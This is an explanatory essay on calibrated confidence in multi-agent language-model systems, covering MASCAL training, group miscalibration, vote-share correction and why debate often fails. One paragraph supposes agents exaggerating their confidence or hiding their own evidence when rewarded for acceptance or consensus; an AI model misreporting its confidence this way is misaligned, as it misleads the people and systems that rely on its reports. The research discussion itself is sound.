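Unlike Olivia and Paul, AI agents can learn to read one another's confidence. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* describes a training method called MASCAL, in which the agents are copies of Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The first agent answers a question, assesses in writing how reliable its answer is, and ends with a probability. The program calculates this probability from how strongly the model favours a special token for high confidence over one for low confidence, so the model doesn't need to write out a figure.

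The training has separate goals for these steps. The agent earns a reward if its answer is right. Its written assessment earns a reward of 1 minus the Brier score of the probability. A penalty also adjusts the probability directly whenever it is too high or too low.

The second agent then trains on the first agent's real reports, including its mistakes. To find where the confidence figure matters, the program hides it and checks which of the second agent's words become more or less likely. Those words get extra weight in training, so the second agent learns more from the decisions in which it used the figure.

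The researchers tested this in four settings. In a handoff, the first agent looks up part of the answer to a question and the second completes it. In fusion, two agents research the same part and a third combines their reports. In the logic and mathematics tasks, the second agent reviews the first one's complete answer. The table compares MASCAL with teams that trained on the same tasks but passed on no confidence figure. The last two columns show a trained MASCAL team with the figure hidden or replaced with a random number.

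| Setting | No confidence sent | MASCAL | MASCAL, figure hidden | MASCAL, figure random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 47.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| Fusion | 54.8% | 61.5% | 55.0% | 54.8% |
| Logic review | 73.9% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics review | 72.9% | 78.7% | 77.4% | 73.1% |

The Brier score for the final answers also fell, from 0.45 to 0.19 in the handoff and from 0.26 to 0.08 in mathematics.

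Without a confidence figure, the handoff team did worse than a single trained agent, which got 50.5% right. The second agent couldn't tell good reports from bad ones and built on both. With MASCAL, the second agent searched more when the first was unsure. In the two search settings, hiding the figure removed almost all of the improvement. That test may overstate how much the figure helps, because the agent had learned to depend on it.

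The reviewers depended on the figure much less. They kept most of their improvement when it was hidden, so the improvement must have come mainly from something else in the training. A reviewer can often see whether a proof works by reading it, but an agent that receives a fact from someone else's search may be able to check it only by searching again. Calibrated confidence seems to be most valuable when the reader can't easily judge the work but can act on the reported doubt.

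Random confidence figures lowered accuracy in mathematics by 5.6 points, while hiding the figures lowered it by only 1.3. An agent that trusts confidence reports can therefore do worse with bad reports than with none. The researchers draw the same conclusion from another test, in which fusion fell to 51.8%, below the team that sent no confidence. But in that test they removed the calibration penalty only from the training of the agent that reads the reports. The reports were as well calibrated as before, so the test doesn't show the effect of poorly calibrated reports.

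None of these tests used a consistently overconfident sender. A reader trained on such a sender's reports could learn to correct them and lose little. MASCAL also made the confidence figures better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the first agent, the right answer had the higher confidence 87% of the time, compared with 79% without calibration training. Some of the benefit may therefore come from this better separation rather than from calibration.

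Calibrated figures have the advantage of meaning the same thing to every reader. The researchers took agents that had trained with a single handoff and tested them on longer chains, without further training. With three handoffs, MASCAL got 20.2% of these much harder questions right, and the team without confidence reports got 17.2%. The difference in calibration was far larger, with Brier scores of 0.17 for MASCAL and 0.67 for the other team. Without calibration training, that team had become very sure of answers that were mostly wrong.

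A calibrated final confidence figure also helps whoever runs the system. When MASCAL answered only the fifth of questions where its confidence was highest, it was right 86–97% of the time, depending on the task. Sending the least confident fifth of handoff answers back for another search raised accuracy by 0.74 points, whereas rechecking a random fifth lowered it slightly. All of this depends on training questions with known answers, which many jobs for AI agents don't provide.

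### Calibrated members and a miscalibrated group

A group can be miscalibrated even if each of its members is calibrated. Suppose two weather models each start from a 50% chance of rain and, after using their evidence, give a 70% chance. Averaging their forecasts gives 70%, which is right if they both relied on the same satellite image. If their evidence was independent, the true chance is 84%, as it was for Erin and Frank when both had good news, so the average is underconfident. A formula that treats the forecasts as independent gives 84% either way, which is overconfident if they relied on the same image. Whoever combines the forecasts needs to know how much evidence they share, and can't learn this from each model's calibration.

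Wang (2026) argues in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* that incentives add a further problem, because agents with correlated beliefs will all understate the chance of uncommon events if each tries to get the best Brier score for itself. This would be surprising, since the Brier score rewards honest estimates.

The proof assumes that the true chance of an event is the average of the agents' beliefs. Suppose there are two agents whose beliefs average 30% and have a correlation of 0.5. An agent that believes 60% can expect the other to believe about 45%. The true chance is then 52.5% on average, so the agent should report 52.5%. But an agent that believes 10% should report 15%. The reports move toward 30% from both sides, so they still average 30% and there is no general understatement. An agent whose 60% beliefs come true only 52.5% of the time was also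 overconfident to begin with, and its report corrects that.

Wang's measurements are also inconclusive. In the main simulation, five agents understated the chance by 0.375 on average, and the share of events that the group missed rose from 2.8% to 20.3%. But the bias was almost as large, at 0.353, in a simulation where the agents' beliefs were uncorrelated, so correlation can't be the main cause. In another simulation, with 2 to 50 agents, the average deviation never exceeded about 0.012. Wang also combined five models' predictions on real data about network attacks and card fraud. The predictions were very highly correlated, but every method of combining them gave an average calibration error below four percentage points.

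Agents are more likely to report strategically when they are rewarded for something other than accuracy. An agent rewarded whenever someone accepts its answer has a reason to exaggerate its confidence. An agent penalized for departing from the consensus has a reason to hide its own evidence, which can start an information cascade. Wang suggests rewarding each agent according to how much its report improves the group's decision, as the bonus does in the teamwork example.

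### When agreement misleads

The share of a panel's votes that an answer gets can be far from the chance that the answer is right. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* measured this gap on five sets of questions and found that it averaged 18 percentage points, ranging from 11 to 25 across the sets.

When agents work independently, the vote share can understate how likely an answer is to be right. Suppose five agents solve a problem that has one right answer and a hundred plausible wrong ones. Each agent has a 40% chance of being right, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. If two agents answer 42 and the other three each give a different answer, 42 gets only 40% of the votes. But two agents would rarely make the same mistake by chance, so 42 is right about 94% of the time. In experiments, independent agents showed this kind of underconfidence when solving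 school mathematics problems.

Communication can have the opposite effect. If the first agent says 42 and the other four copy it, the vote is unanimous, but 42 is still right only 40% of the time. The researchers found that majorities were overconfident when agents passed their answers along a chain on questions about common misconceptions. They correct for this by comparing each panel with the same agents answering alone, to learn how much of the agreement came from communication.

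A simpler correction is to check how often past panels with a given vote share were right and report that rate as the panel's confidence. This reduced the average gap to 7–8 points. But a fixed correction can't distinguish a unanimous vote of independent agents from one in which four copied the first, so it has to be redone when the agents communicate differently.

### Why debate often adds nothing

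When groups of language models debate, they often return to the answer that most of them gave at the start, even when it was wrong. This can stop debate from helping when one member has spotted something that the others missed. Agents who see popularity counts can make an early favourite permanent in the same way. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, explain this return to the majority answer with a model from earlier work by Choi and colleagues.

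Each agent in the model keeps points for every possible answer, and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the points. After each round, it adds one point for every answer it heard. Suppose all five agents begin with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one. On average, three of the five answers in the first round are right and two are wrong. Each agent then has 9 points for the right answer and 6 for the wrong one, so its chance of giving the right answer is still 60%. A particular debate may move the agents towards the right answer or away from it, but on average debate doesn't change their chance of giving it.

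Sharing confidence can move a group towards the right answer. Suppose agents state 80% confidence when they are right and 60% when they are wrong, and listeners add 0.8 or 0.6 points to that answer's tally. If the right answer starts with 6 points and the wrong one with 4, three right answers and two wrong ones bring the tally to 8.4 against 5.2, which raises the right answer's share from 60% to 62%. Zhu and colleagues proved that beliefs in this model move towards the truth on average if more confident answers are more often right.

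This condition is weaker than calibration. If every agent states 95% whether it is right or wrong, the tally becomes 8.85 against 5.9, which is 60% again. Uniform overconfidence doesn't mislead this group, but the group misses the chance to improve. If agents are more confident when they are wrong, beliefs move away from the truth.

Zhu and colleagues trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence stated by others. Five copies of a model then debated for five rounds. Ordinary debate did worse than a simple majority vote in 11 of 16 comparisons. Debate with stated confidence beat the vote in 15 of 16, by up to 6 percentage points, although many of the gains were below 2 points.

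Part of the improvement could come from the extra training. To check, Zhu and colleagues also trained models to pick the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence. When both kinds of group started from a varied set of answers, the groups rewarded for accurate confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, typically by about one point. Calibrated confidence therefore seems to help in debates, but less than it did in MASCAL's handoffs. Debaters all work on the same question and can judge one another's arguments, so a confidence figure may add less.

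### Minorities that are right

Overconfidence might seem to protect a group against conformity. Suppose two of five agents have the right answer to a yes-or-no question and three have the wrong one. If the two defer to the majority, the group gets the answer wrong. If they overrate their own evidence, they keep their answer, as the entrepreneurs in Bernardo and Welch's model do.

But two stubborn agents in a group of five are still outvoted. If all five are stubborn, none changes its answer, and the group's answer is the first majority vote. This is sometimes better than the result of a debate. On school mathematics problems, five copies of the Qwen model were right 90.8% of the time by majority vote and 84.7% after an ordinary debate, so stubbornness would have kept their accuracy about six points higher. Voting without a debate would have had the same benefit without requiring any agent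 to be overconfident.

To do better than a majority vote, the group has to recognise when the minority has stronger evidence. Suppose the two right agents are each 90% sure, the three wrong ones are each 55% sure, and all five are calibrated and have independent evidence. The minority's combined odds are 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, while the majority's are only about 1.8 to 1. The group should follow the minority, which is right about 98% of the time in such cases. Overconfidence may keep the minority talking, but if all five agents say 95%, the group can't tell that the minority has stronger evidence, and the same calculation favours the majority by 19 to 1.

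Better weighting can't help if no agent starts with the right answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore had each model produce ten answers and started the debate with the five that differed most. The chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Like Zollman's networks of scientists, this method keeps unpopular answers under consideration without requiring anyone to be overconfident in them.

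Stubbornness keeps an agent's own evidence visible to others, as it does in an information cascade. But an agent can do this without being stubborn by reporting two confidence figures, one based only on its own evidence and one that also takes account of what others said. Whoever combines the answers can then weigh the first figure from each agent, which avoids counting anyone's evidence twice because others repeated it.
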